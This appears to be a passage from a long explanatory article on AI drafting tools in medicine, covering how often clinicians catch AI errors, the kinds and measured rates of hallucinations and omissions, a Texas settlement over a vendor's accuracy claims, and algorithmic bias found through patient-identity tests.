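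The study also tested how well one clinician's reply would work as a draft for another clinician, and the reduction was 24%. This affects how to interpret the AI result, because two competent clinicians answering the same message write quite different things. Most of the "edits" in this study would therefore not be corrections of errors. A doctor who insists on her own version would rewrite most of a draft, so drafts save the most time for clinicians who are willing to send a safe and adequate answer that they would not have written themselves.

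Some of the differences matter medically. The researchers estimated that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies, while models without special training or instructions did so in 2%. Clinicians included a treatment plan or recommendation in 19% of replies, compared with 82% for these models.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require some adjustment in her diet. The physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who only checked the draft for false statements could easily have approved it. To see what was missing, the physician had to think through the patient's problem from the beginning, which is the work a draft is supposed to save.

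Dartmouth also says physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves. That is plausible, but the study didn't time anyone, and the hospital didn't use the models to answer real messages. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, thinks changing 75% of a draft may take longer than starting from nothing. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians change less than 30%. Even the best models in the study fall well short of that standard, although Burdick says physicians he works with already save about a quarter of their time on short messages.

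Scribe notes also take time to check. Biro and Ratwani describe a test in which two physicians acted out 11 scripted visits while two AI scribes recorded them. Of the 44 draft notes this produced, 31 contained errors. The physicians took almost four and a half minutes to correct each note. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would need about an hour and a half, which might still be quicker than writing the notes but is very different from signing each one after five seconds.

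Time to review a draft only helps if the clinician also has something to check it against. Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend comparing AI-written letters and discharge summaries with the patient's record, since omissions don't show in a fluent summary. After a long hospital stay, that means going back through the chart the AI was meant to condense. A doctor who reads only the summary can judge little beyond whether it sounds right.

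### How many errors do clinicians notice?

The most direct evidence comes from a simulation that Biro, Ratwani and their colleagues published in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians to answer 18 patient messages using AI drafts, which the physicians could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained planted errors:

- a misspelled medication name;
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
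- a reply that failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent;
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug when they suggested diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five of the 20 caught the problem with the child's reply.

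An edit is also weak evidence that a physician caught the error in a draft. At least 13 physicians missed each of the four errors, but no more than nine sent that draft unedited, so at least four physicians edited each draft and left the error in. Leaving out a "send now" button, as UC San Diego Health did, would not have stopped those physicians from sending the errors.

Most of the physicians in the exercise sent dangerous advice to an imaginary patient, yet they still rated the tool highly afterward. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 95% found the drafts helpful, 90% found them trustworthy, 75% thought they were safe to use and 70% thought they were accurate. A hospital that surveyed its doctors about a new tool could get similarly good ratings and mistake them for evidence of safety.

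The study is small, and all its physicians came from one hospital system. Its results also depend heavily on the four errors that the researchers chose. Physicians might have caught a different error, such as recommending a drug to which the patient was allergic, more or less often. The messages were fictitious, and a doctor who knew the child might have recognized the danger.

Other features of the study probably made the physicians more careful than usual. They knew they were taking part in research, and more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error. In a clinic where 2% of drafts are hazardous, a physician could read dozens in a row without finding anything wrong and might start paying less attention. The finding that physicians caught about a third of the errors is therefore better treated as a warning about what can happen than as a fixed rate for every tool.

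The emergency physicians did much better with the invented splint, which five out of six removed. That was a single error, so the comparison is weak, but a plausible reason for the difference is that physicians could see the splint on the page and question it. The reply about the child left out a diagnosis, which the reader had to think of independently. Biro and Ratwani note that missing content can be harder to spot than incorrect content, and suggest that software could highlight critical details such as medication names for the physician to verify. Highlighting might well have helped with the misspelled drug, but it can't point out a diagnosis that isn't in the draft.

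### Do clinicians correct what they notice?

This is probably the safest of the four premises. A doctor who sees the wrong dose in a note has good reason to fix it, and the fix usually takes seconds. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) compared AI scribes' drafts with the versions clinicians edited and found frequent changes to names, medication doses and details of tests and procedures. Clinicians also turned long paragraphs into lists and removed passages that didn't fit the visit.

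Studies of edits can only find the errors that somebody noticed, not the ones that remained. But they make it hard to argue that clinicians approve everything without checking it.

Clinicians can also discard a draft reply and write their own. Across the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used no more than about 20% of drafts on average, and in one pilot they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. Discarding drafts protects patients considerably. If clinicians discarded 80% of the 10,000 drafts, good and bad alike, only about 40 of the 200 hazardous ones would remain. If they then noticed a third of those, about 27 would be left.

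That protection exists only because the drafts are not yet very useful, and it would shrink as they improved. It is already much weaker for AI scribes. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians typically changed only 9% of the words in a note.

A clinician may also correct a draft only partly. Some physicians in the MedStar simulation who edited a faulty reply without removing the danger may have sensed a problem but failed to fix it fully. The simulation measured only whether the reply was safe when sent, so its two-thirds figure includes both errors that physicians missed and errors that they did not fully fix.

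A correction also has to come before the patient acts on the mistake, which Phase Two of Utah's trial does not guarantee.

### A better tool may get less scrutiny

In practice, the error rate, the share reviewed and the share noticed affect one another. The worked example treats them as independent, as if a hospital could improve one without changing the others.

The Romanian survey gives some evidence of this. Users who trusted the AI more checked a smaller share of its outputs, although the link was moderate (a correlation of −0.31, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect one). Users who had found a clinically relevant error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who had not, but people who check more will also find more errors. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't establish whether clinicians check less because they trust the tool or trust it because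 they check too little to find its mistakes.

If trust does reduce checking, a more accurate tool could let more errors reach patients. Suppose a tool writes 10,000 drafts, 2% of them hazardous, and clinicians read them all and notice 95% of the errors. Ten of the 200 hazardous drafts get through. An update then halves the error rate to 1%, but the clinicians, who now rarely see a mistake, begin to notice only 80%. Of the 100 hazardous drafts, 20 now get through, twice as many as before the update.

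These numbers are invented too, and a large enough improvement in accuracy would outweigh any loss of attention. At an error rate of 0.1%, only ten drafts in 10,000 would be hazardous, even if nobody read them. The danger is greatest for tools that are good enough to be trusted but still make serious mistakes fairly often. The MedStar researchers suspected a similar effect in their own experiment, with physicians less alert to the four flawed drafts because most of the others were fine.

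Which drafts clinicians skip also matters, because reading 70% of all drafts doesn't necessarily mean reading 70% of the hazardous ones. A clinician who knows where the AI tends to fail might read 90% of the hazardous drafts and skip mostly harmless ones. If she noticed a third of the errors in what she read, about 140 of the 200 would get through, instead of 153. But if she skipped the drafts that looked most polished, and many of the dangerous omissions were in those, she might read only half of the hazardous drafts, and about 167 would get through.

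The formula gives the right answer only if a hospital measures each share among the drafts that contain errors. It would have to know what share of the faulty drafts someone read, what share of the errors in those drafts the reader noticed, and what share of the noticed errors the reader fixed. A hospital that takes its error rate from a vendor, its reading rate from a staff survey and its detection rate from a simulation elsewhere may get an answer that is far from the truth.

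In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, Danielle Bitterman, a cancer doctor and AI researcher, similarly called keeping a human in the loop on draft replies "an essential safety step" but not "a single solution". Her reason was that clinicians who come to rely on AI could miss errors that harm patients.

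## Hallucinations and omissions in clinical text

Five of six emergency physicians removed an invented splint from an AI draft, but only five of 20 primary care physicians fixed a reply that overlooked a child's possible diabetic emergency. One of many differences between the two tests was that the first error was a false statement and the second was an omission. How much protection review gives therefore depends on which errors a tool makes as well as how many.

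### How a model comes to write unsupported text

A language model writes a note one fragment at a time. It calculates which fragments are likely to come next, given its instructions, the transcript of the visit and the text so far, and adds one of them. No step compares the finished sentence with the conversation. Most of a typical note is accurate because the transcript strongly affects the calculation. But patterns from the model's training text also affect it, and they can outweigh the transcript where it contains little information.

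Suppose a doctor listens to a patient's chest without saying what she hears. In ordinary medical notes, a phrase such as "lungs clear" often follows the examination heading, so the model may write it there. Even if the phrase is true, it is a hallucination because nothing in the recording supports it.

Models can also repeat false statements from their source. HIT Consultant quoted Eyal Klang, who leads work on generative AI at Mount Sinai in New York, as saying that the wording of a claim affects these models more than its accuracy does. An AI summary may therefore repeat a doctor's mistake if the patient's chart states it in confident medical language.

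Better instructions can reduce hallucinations and omissions but may not eliminate them. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) describe 18 experiments, most of which tested ways of getting GPT-4 to write notes from mock consultations with family doctors. All the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe. In one prompt, they instructed the model to add nothing that was not in the transcript and to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where it had nothing to report. They then revised the prompt, partly by letting the model mark a problem's status as unknown. Across 25 notes, hallucinations that could affect the patient's care fell from four to one, and omissions of that kind from 24 to 10.

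The notes got much worse after another change, in which the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Serious hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, and serious omissions from 24 to 47. A plausible reason is that any mistake or gap in the list carried over into the note.

Ambient scribes use software to turn speech into text before a language model writes the note. Errors in this first step can make the note wrong even if the model summarizes the transcript perfectly. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a scribe that transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient was having no fun.

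### Five kinds of error

An invented fact has no basis in the source. In the UC Davis scribe pilot, Taylor and colleagues reported a draft that included advice about substance abuse the doctor had never given. Some invented facts contradict the conversation, such as a statement that a patient has no chest pain when the patient complained of it. Asgari and colleagues classed about 30% of the hallucinations they found as contradictions and considered these the most worrying, since a later reader may be unable to tell which version is true.

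A wrong inference connects real facts in a way the source does not support. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had GPT-4 summarize 70 simulated patient records. In one summary, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, because the diabetes was getting worse. The doctor had increased it because the patient was tolerating the lower dose, and the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was worse had not yet been done.

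A misattribution attaches real information to the wrong person or event. One UC Davis draft listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's. The cardiology clinic found that a draft had recorded a patient's account of their cancer history as an instruction from the cardiologist, "Advice: continue chemotherapy."

One of the omissions at UC Davis was a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a medication change. Weight loss and fatigue together can be early signs of serious disease.

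The fifth kind occurs in tools that cite their sources, where a citation can lead to a real document that does not support the claim. Scout, a tool that Gao and colleagues built at Duke University, answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to a source document. If a summary says that a patient is allergic to penicillin but cites a 2019 clinic letter saying that the patient's mother is allergic, the reader has to open the letter to discover the error.

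Some errors both omit a fact and state something false. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a 2026 test of a scribe that used video as well as sound, includes a case in which the scribe left out a patient's prawn allergy and falsely recorded that the patient had no known allergies.

### Which errors a reviewer can see

A reviewer can spot a few errors from the draft alone. A doctor who reads "plant care" in a list of medications will know it is a mistake. In Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, a junior doctor noticed that a scribe had written "axial dressing" instead of Aquacel, a brand of wound dressing. These errors look odd to anyone who knows the subject, so they are probably less dangerous than a wrong dose that looks normal.

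Most invented facts and misattributions in a visit note look normal, so the reviewer needs to remember the visit to catch them. A doctor will probably know that she didn't discuss substance abuse, at least if she reads the draft soon after the visit. At UC Davis, physicians assessed half of the drafts more than 3.9 hours after the visit and a quarter more than 21 hours after. A doctor who has since seen a dozen other patients may need the recording to tell whether an anxiety drug was the patient's or the spouse's.

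Readers can't rely on memory to check a summary of a long record they have never seen. The wrong reason for the metformin increase was medically plausible, and the clinician who caught it did so by going back to the full record. In the same study, clinicians took a median of seven minutes to read a record of ten consultations before summarizing it, while GPT-4 produced its summary in 16 seconds. A standard appointment with a British family doctor lasts ten minutes. A doctor who fully checked the AI's summary would spend most of the time it was supposed to save.

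Links to the record can make a summary quicker to check, because the reader can go straight to the relevant passage. However, links only help with claims in the summary, so they can't lead the reader to a note that the summary should have mentioned but left out.

An omission leaves nothing on the page to notice, so the reviewer has to think of what should be there. A fixed template makes this easier for predictable items. If every note has a line for allergies, a doctor may notice that the line is empty or reads "not mentioned" and ask the patient. A template doesn't help with unpredictable items, such as a symptom the patient mentions while leaving.

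Deciding what to leave out also takes judgment. *For the record* points out that transcribing speech means being faithful to the words, while writing a note means choosing what is relevant. Every useful summary omits most of its source, and two good doctors may disagree about whether a detail should have stayed in.

A reviewer with the full record can still be misled if the record is wrong. Suppose an AI scribe adds a false history of osteoporosis to a note, and the doctor signs it without noticing the error. Six months later, another AI tool includes osteoporosis in a summary of the chart. A doctor who checks the summary against the chart will find the diagnosis in a note signed by a colleague. The second tool has not hallucinated, because the chart supports its statement.

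### How often these errors occur

Asgari and colleagues had two doctors compare every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes and also searched the transcripts for relevant statements that the notes had left out. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested the same model on the records of 100 real emergency visits.

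The UC Davis figures come from physicians who judged a commercial scribe's drafts from their own visits in the summer of 2024. A later pilot at Stanford used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model from Google, to summarize hospital stays. According to Stanford University (2026), 11 hospital physicians received a summary for each of their patients every morning for ten weeks, starting in August 2025, and could ignore it. TechTarget reported the error rates for 100 of the summaries.

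The most alarming recent figure comes from an August 2026 preprint, which no journal has yet reviewed. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues examined Epic IP Insights, a summarization tool in the electronic records of a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) brought their results to a wider audience.

| Evaluation | Task | Unit | With hallucinations | With omissions |
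|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes from mock consultations | Sentence | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Kornblith | Summaries of emergency visits | Whole summary | 42% | 47% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Clinic notes from a scribe | Whole note | 11.5% | 18% |
| Stanford pilot | Summaries of hospital stays | Whole summary | 2% | 25% |
| August 2026 preprint | Summaries of hospital charts | Single fact | 11.79% | – |

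Omissions were more common than hallucinations in all four evaluations that report both. Hallucinations were more likely to be serious. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. They found that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with about 17% of omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of any single error, but there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations 286 to 84. At UC Davis the numbers were closer, with a serious hallucination in nine notes and a serious omission in seven.

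Both studies probably missed some errors. Asgari and colleagues worked from written transcripts, so their count does not include errors a scribe makes in transcribing speech. The UC Davis physicians could report an omission only if they still remembered the missing detail hours later. Their severity ratings also depended on each physician's judgment. When one draft wrongly stated that a patient was taking methadone, an opioid, the physician rated the error three out of five, but another physician might have rated it five.

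The 1.47% hallucination rate is an average over good and bad versions of the software. More than a quarter of the hallucinations came from the failed attempt to extract facts first. The version with the fewest serious errors had two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. But the researchers had refined their prompts on the same kind of short mock consultation, so the software might well do worse with real patients.

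The Epic result comes from an AI detector that divided summaries into single facts, about 60 per summary, and flagged 11.79% of the facts as hallucinations, an average of about seven per summary. Yesil Science's headline makes it sound as though one summary in eight contains a hallucination, but if the detector is right, a doctor who reads these summaries will meet hallucinations much more often than that.

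The detector might be wrong. The researchers compared it with physicians' judgments on only five summaries, and the two agreed on about 97% of 295 facts. Assuming the detector behaved the same way on the other summaries, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms, and nearer 15% if they were all hallucinations it had missed. Neither rate would be reassuring, but five summaries are too few to show which is more accurate.

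The Epic tool also used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be unfair because hospital charts are repetitive and most of the notes may have added nothing. But someone who reads only the summary cannot know whether the tool skipped an important note. The researchers compared 385 pairs of summaries, each pair produced by running the tool twice, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. So a nurse may later generate a summary that differs from the one a doctor carefully checked.

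### How people compare

Clinicians' notes also contain hallucinations and omissions. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions. Shemtob and colleagues found 11 inaccuracies in 70 summaries by GPT-4 and 12 in 70 by clinicians, and the raters thought GPT-4 was less likely to leave out something important.

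Evidence from hospital discharge summaries is mixed. UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases* reports that physicians at Stony Brook University compared summaries of 60 long hospital stays and found fewer omissions in the AI's than in the human-written ones. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones* describes a comparison of 100 other stays, in which the AI's summaries had more omissions than physicians' summaries but were just as likely to contain hallucinations.

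In that second comparison, the researchers suggested that some physicians had included things they knew about the patient but had never written in the chart. Such a statement counts as a hallucination, even if it is true, because the chart does not support it. A language model has no such knowledge, so anything it adds that is not in the chart is a guess. Equal rates of unsupported statements may therefore not mean equal rates of false ones.

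### One set of notes, many error rates

The lowest and highest hallucination rates for GPT-4 in the table are 1.47% and 42%. The difference looks enormous, but most of it could come from counting sentences in one case and whole summaries in the other. A note in Asgari and colleagues' study had about 29 sentences on average, and each sentence was a chance for an error. If hallucinations occur at random, the share of notes with at least one is:

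**share of notes = 1 − (1 − rate per sentence)ⁿ**

Here *n* is the number of sentences in a note. For a note with 29 sentences and a rate of 1.47%, the result is about 35%. The same 450 notes can therefore produce several very different figures.

| What someone counts in the 450 notes | Result |
|---|---|
| Major hallucinations, as a share of sentences | 0.65% |
| All hallucinations, as a share of sentences | 1.47% |
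| Major hallucinations per 100 notes | About 19 |
| Notes with any hallucination, if they occur at random | About 35% |
| All hallucinations per 100 notes | About 42 |

A company could accurately report that these notes were more than 99% free of major hallucinations, and a critic that about a third of them contained something made up. A doctor couldn't tell from either figure alone how often a note needed an important correction.

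The reported rate of hallucinations also depends on the threshold for counting a note. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* reports the share of nursing notes with hallucinations under a strict rule and a relaxed one. The strict rule counts a note if any of its claims lacks support, while the relaxed rule counts it only if more than 5% of its claims do. A note with 20 claims, one of them an invented drug allergy, would count under the strict rule but not under the relaxed one.

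A hallucination rate does not measure harm. In Kornblith's study, 42% of the emergency summaries contained a hallucination, but the average harm score across errors was 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors had the potential to cause permanent harm or worse. The UC Davis scribe had a much lower hallucination rate, yet physicians found an error with a risk of serious harm in about one note in 19. The two groups of doctors used different scales and judged different kinds of text, so these results do not show that the scribe was more dangerous.

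It is also hard to say how much newer models have improved. Stanford's 2% hallucination rate is far below GPT-4's 42%, probably partly because the model is better. But the Stanford reviewers counted inaccuracies separately and found them in 20% of summaries. Another team might have called some of those inaccuracies hallucinations. Kornblith also counted inaccuracies separately and found them in 10%.

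Hallucination rates are hard to compare across studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review in which only one of 30 studies had analyzed the risk to patients. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* did not combine its sources' results into one rate, because the models, settings and definitions differed too much.

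### A vendor's claim of less than one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and drafts notes. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Both figures equal 1 in 100,000, but a hospital manager might easily mistake them for two separate achievements.

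"One per 100,000" is also unclear without a unit. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by then. If the rate applied to whole summaries, fewer than 54 of them would have contained a severe hallucination. If it applied to sentences and each summary had 20, there could have been about 1,000 severe hallucinations.

Such a low rate is very hard to demonstrate by checking. If reviewers examine *n* outputs and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To support a claim of less than 1 per 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 outputs without finding an error. Asgari and colleagues checked about 13,000 sentences in what they believed was the largest manual evaluation of AI-written clinical notes. Finding no errors would only have supported a rate below about 1 in 4,300. They found major hallucinations at a rate of about 650 per 100,000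 sentences, although Pieces may have meant something narrower by "severe".

In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company real-time patient data so its software could write summaries for their staff. Paxton's office alleged that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. It relied on the state's general consumer protection law, which bans misleading claims in any trade. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) explains that many other states have similar laws, so a prosecutor elsewhere could bring such a case without any law about AI.

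Pieces paid nothing, but it agreed to describe its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure that hospital staff who use them in patient care know how far to rely on them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*. The second commitment matters for clinician review because the company had promised that its product wrote notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes it. A doctor who had read that, and believed that severe errors occurred less than once in 100,000 outputs, would have had little reason to check the notes closely.

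The company denied any wrongdoing and told Healthcare Dive that it believed its error rate was accurate. It also said the attorney general's press release dangerously misrepresented the agreement, which it described as a voluntary assurance with no financial settlement. The case therefore did not establish the true rate.

Vendors can give more useful information than a single rate. Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, has published its internal guidelines for classifying errors, first by how well the conversation supports a claim, from direct support through reasonable and questionable inferences to contradiction, and then by how serious the error would be. A hospital that knows these categories can at least ask which ones count as errors in an advertised accuracy figure. If questionable inferences count as accurate, for example, the wrong reason for the metformin increase might not be counted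 as an error.

A hospital can also measure the errors itself, but the result depends on who does the checking. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 study at a single medical group, assessed a scribe's safety by asking clinicians to audit a random selection of their own notes. It explains that independent validation is difficult because the underlying models are proprietary. A self-audit is easy to run, but a doctor who failed to notice an omission when signing the note may well miss it again in the audit, unless she can compare the note with the recording.

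## Algorithmic bias and the limits of reviewing one patient at a time

A doctor with the recording and enough time could find every invented or missing fact in a scribe's note. Algorithmic bias is harder to find because it is a pattern across groups of patients, and one patient's file may contain no sign of it.

### What counts as bias

Bias has to be systematic, so a tool can fail a patient without being biased against the group she belongs to. If an AI image reader misses one in ten lung cancers among women and the same share among men, the women whose cancers it misses are affected by random error.

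Language models can also give different answers to the same question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, and in 17.9% of pairs for decisions about caution with controlled substances. A doctor who changes a patient's race in a prompt and gets different advice may therefore have seen only random variation.

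A difference between groups also doesn't count as bias if it is clinically justified. The physician in the Dartmouth example asked a nauseated 32-year-old woman whether she might be pregnant. If a tool raised that question only with women, the difference would be clinically justified.

Clinicians have their own biases. Young and Matthews describe a study of emergency care in which women were less likely than men with similar pain scores to receive an opioid (45% versus 56%). A model trained on such records may recommend less pain relief for women, and a doctor with the same bias may see nothing wrong with the recommendation.

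### Where the bias comes from

Some patients are missing from training data because of how they use health care. Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI*, point out that people who cannot use an online health system are less likely to have reported their own symptoms and outcomes there. A model trained on those reports will have less data about these people to learn from.

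Data that represents patients well in one place may not do so in another. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) tested software that predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. A model from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, performed poorly in Maryland and Florida when used as supplied. Retraining it on local data made it more accurate and reduced the bias between groups. Results also varied widely between hospitals, so a vendor's fairness test done elsewhere is not enough on its own.

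Developers often cannot measure what they want to predict, so they use a proxy, something easier to measure that should track it. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the best-known failure of this kind, a commercial program that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. *The doctor's blind spot*, by mlib, recounts that the program used past spending as a proxy for need. Less had been spent on Black patients because they faced barriers to care, so the program scored them lower than equally sick white patients. The researchers estimated that this cut the number of Black patients flagged for help by more than half. The bias largely disappeared when they had the program predict health instead of spending. Race was not an input, so a clinician who checked the inputs for racial bias would have found none.

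Medical records can also be less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that doctors screen for and diagnose COPD, a chronic lung disease, less often in Black patients. A model trained on recorded diagnoses will count undiagnosed patients as healthy, and anyone who checks it against the same records will mark those mistakes as correct.

The wording of a record can influence a language model too. Young and Matthews cite an audit of AI advice for emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, in which stigmatizing language pushed the advice toward less aggressive care, and even one sentence could have an effect. A doctor's skeptical remark about a patient's pain could therefore influence the advice another doctor receives a year later.

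### Six missed cases out of thirty

Suppose a tool for detecting a serious disease misses 10% of cases in one group of patients and 20% in another. If a clinician uses it on 30 patients from the second group who have the disease, she can expect it to miss six of them, compared with about three if it worked as well for them as for the first group.

| Among 30 patients with the disease | If the tool misses 10% | If the tool misses 20% |
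|---|---|---|
| Expected misses | 3 | 6 |
| Chance of six or more misses | 7% | 57% |
| Chance of three or fewer misses | 65% | 12% |

Even six misses would be only weak evidence of bias, since a tool that missed 10% would produce six or more about 7% of the time. In a hospital with 100 such clinicians and a fair tool, about seven would see six or more misses. The biased tool would also have a 12% chance of missing three or fewer of her patients, which would give her no reason to suspect it.

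The clinician probably won't learn of all six missed cases. A patient whose disease the tool missed may go home and get the diagnosis months later from another doctor. If she hears about half the misses, she will know of three, the same number she would expect if the tool missed 10% and she heard about every one. She would also have to keep a tally by group, which few clinicians have any reason to do.

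An audit of the whole health system can pool cases. With 1,000 affected patients in each group, it would find about 100 misses in one group and 200 in the other, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in a million audits. About 200 affected patients per group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A clinician who saw 30 affected patients a year from each group would need almost seven years to see that many, and the vendor would probably have updated the tool several times by then.

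The auditors still need to find out which patients had the disease, including those the tool missed. They also need accurate records of which group each patient belongs to. Bennett and colleagues note that records misclassify race more often for Black patients than for white patients, and that researchers sometimes merge small groups into one called "non-White". If a tool worked badly for one of those small groups and well for the rest, the merged figure could look fine.

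Some tools also make case-by-case review harder because clinicians see only the patients the tool has selected. UC Davis Health uses a model that estimates each patient's chance of a hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months. According to *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, staff consider patients above a risk threshold for extra help, with guidance from primary care clinicians. If the model wrongly gives a sick patient a low score, they never see her name, so even careful clinicians can't correct the error by reviewing the list. UC Davis Health formed a team of specialists in population health, equity and information technology, who met for two years to develop and apply a method for finding bias in the model itself.

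### Changing only the patient's identity

Researchers can test for bias without waiting for patients to be harmed. They give a model the same case several times, changing only the description of who the patient is. If the advice changes more often than it does when the description stays the same, the patient's identity is the likely reason.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) summarizes the results of one of the largest such experiments, by Omar and colleagues. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with identical clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models more often directed patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven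 times as often as for other patients. They were also more likely to recommend advanced imaging for patients with high incomes.

Many of these recommendations would probably pass clinician review. A doctor who reads a suggestion to offer a gay patient a mental health assessment might think it considerate, and for some patients it would be. To know that the label "gay" had prompted the suggestion, she would have to see the advice for an otherwise identical patient without that label.

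Other tests have found similar effects. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) examined three Chinese models and found that one of them, Qwen, suggested women needed less pain medication. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 690 scenarios designed to provoke failures. On tasks involving fairness, errors rose by 10–20% when the researchers changed demographic details. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, a company that develops AI for health care. They warn that without systematic audits, these effects may go unnoticed because they don't necessarily look like errors.

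The most careful recent test of pain treatment found much less bias. Young and Matthews gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, a set of pain cases in which the patient was a man or a woman of one of four races. Some versions stated race and sex, while others only implied them through a name. The researchers compared each version with the same case for a white man, and measured how much the answers varied when the case was unchanged. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main panel showed a reliable difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In every comparison of estimated pain, they could rule out a gap of one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

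The researchers' findings on opioids were less conclusive. In a smaller study of four models, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended opioids, which would matter a great deal to patients. The cases were also simulated, and no clinician had reviewed the six that the researchers wrote themselves.

Dose recommendations varied far more with the choice of model than with the patient's identity. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's responses and 93% of another's. Software and prompt formats also differed between configurations, so the model may not explain the whole range. But a hospital that looked only for bias between patients could overlook a much larger difference between products.

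These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different models on different tasks. The results also depend on which social details researchers change. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit that compared AI advice with what later happened to patients. A history of homelessness, psychiatric illness or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance status did not.

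Some of the older findings may also partly reflect random variation. In an earlier study of five commercial models, Young and Matthews found that changing the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of triage decisions. Another group found that six models changed their answers in 2.5% to 23.7% of identical reruns. The tasks were different, so the ranges aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the lower rates in the gender study could be mostly noise, while the highest probably are not. Young and Matthews recommend testing each configuration a hospital uses, which seems right because one model's results are a poor guide to another's.

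### Do clinicians resist biased advice?

An experiment from 2022 suggests that clinicians who make fair decisions on their own may still follow biased advice from software. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Their decisions showed no bias when they had no AI advice, but when a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African American and Muslim men.

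The biased advice had no such effect when the system only flagged features of the situation and left the choice to the participant. This is one of the more encouraging results, because a hospital can change how a tool presents its output even if it can't change the model. The result also shows that reviewers can pass on a bias they don't hold.

Another older study suggests that the effect may last. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) concludes that people who have worked with a biased system on a simulated image-diagnosis task can repeat its errors without it. The images and the disease were invented to keep participants from drawing on prior knowledge, so experienced clinicians working in their own specialty might be harder to influence.

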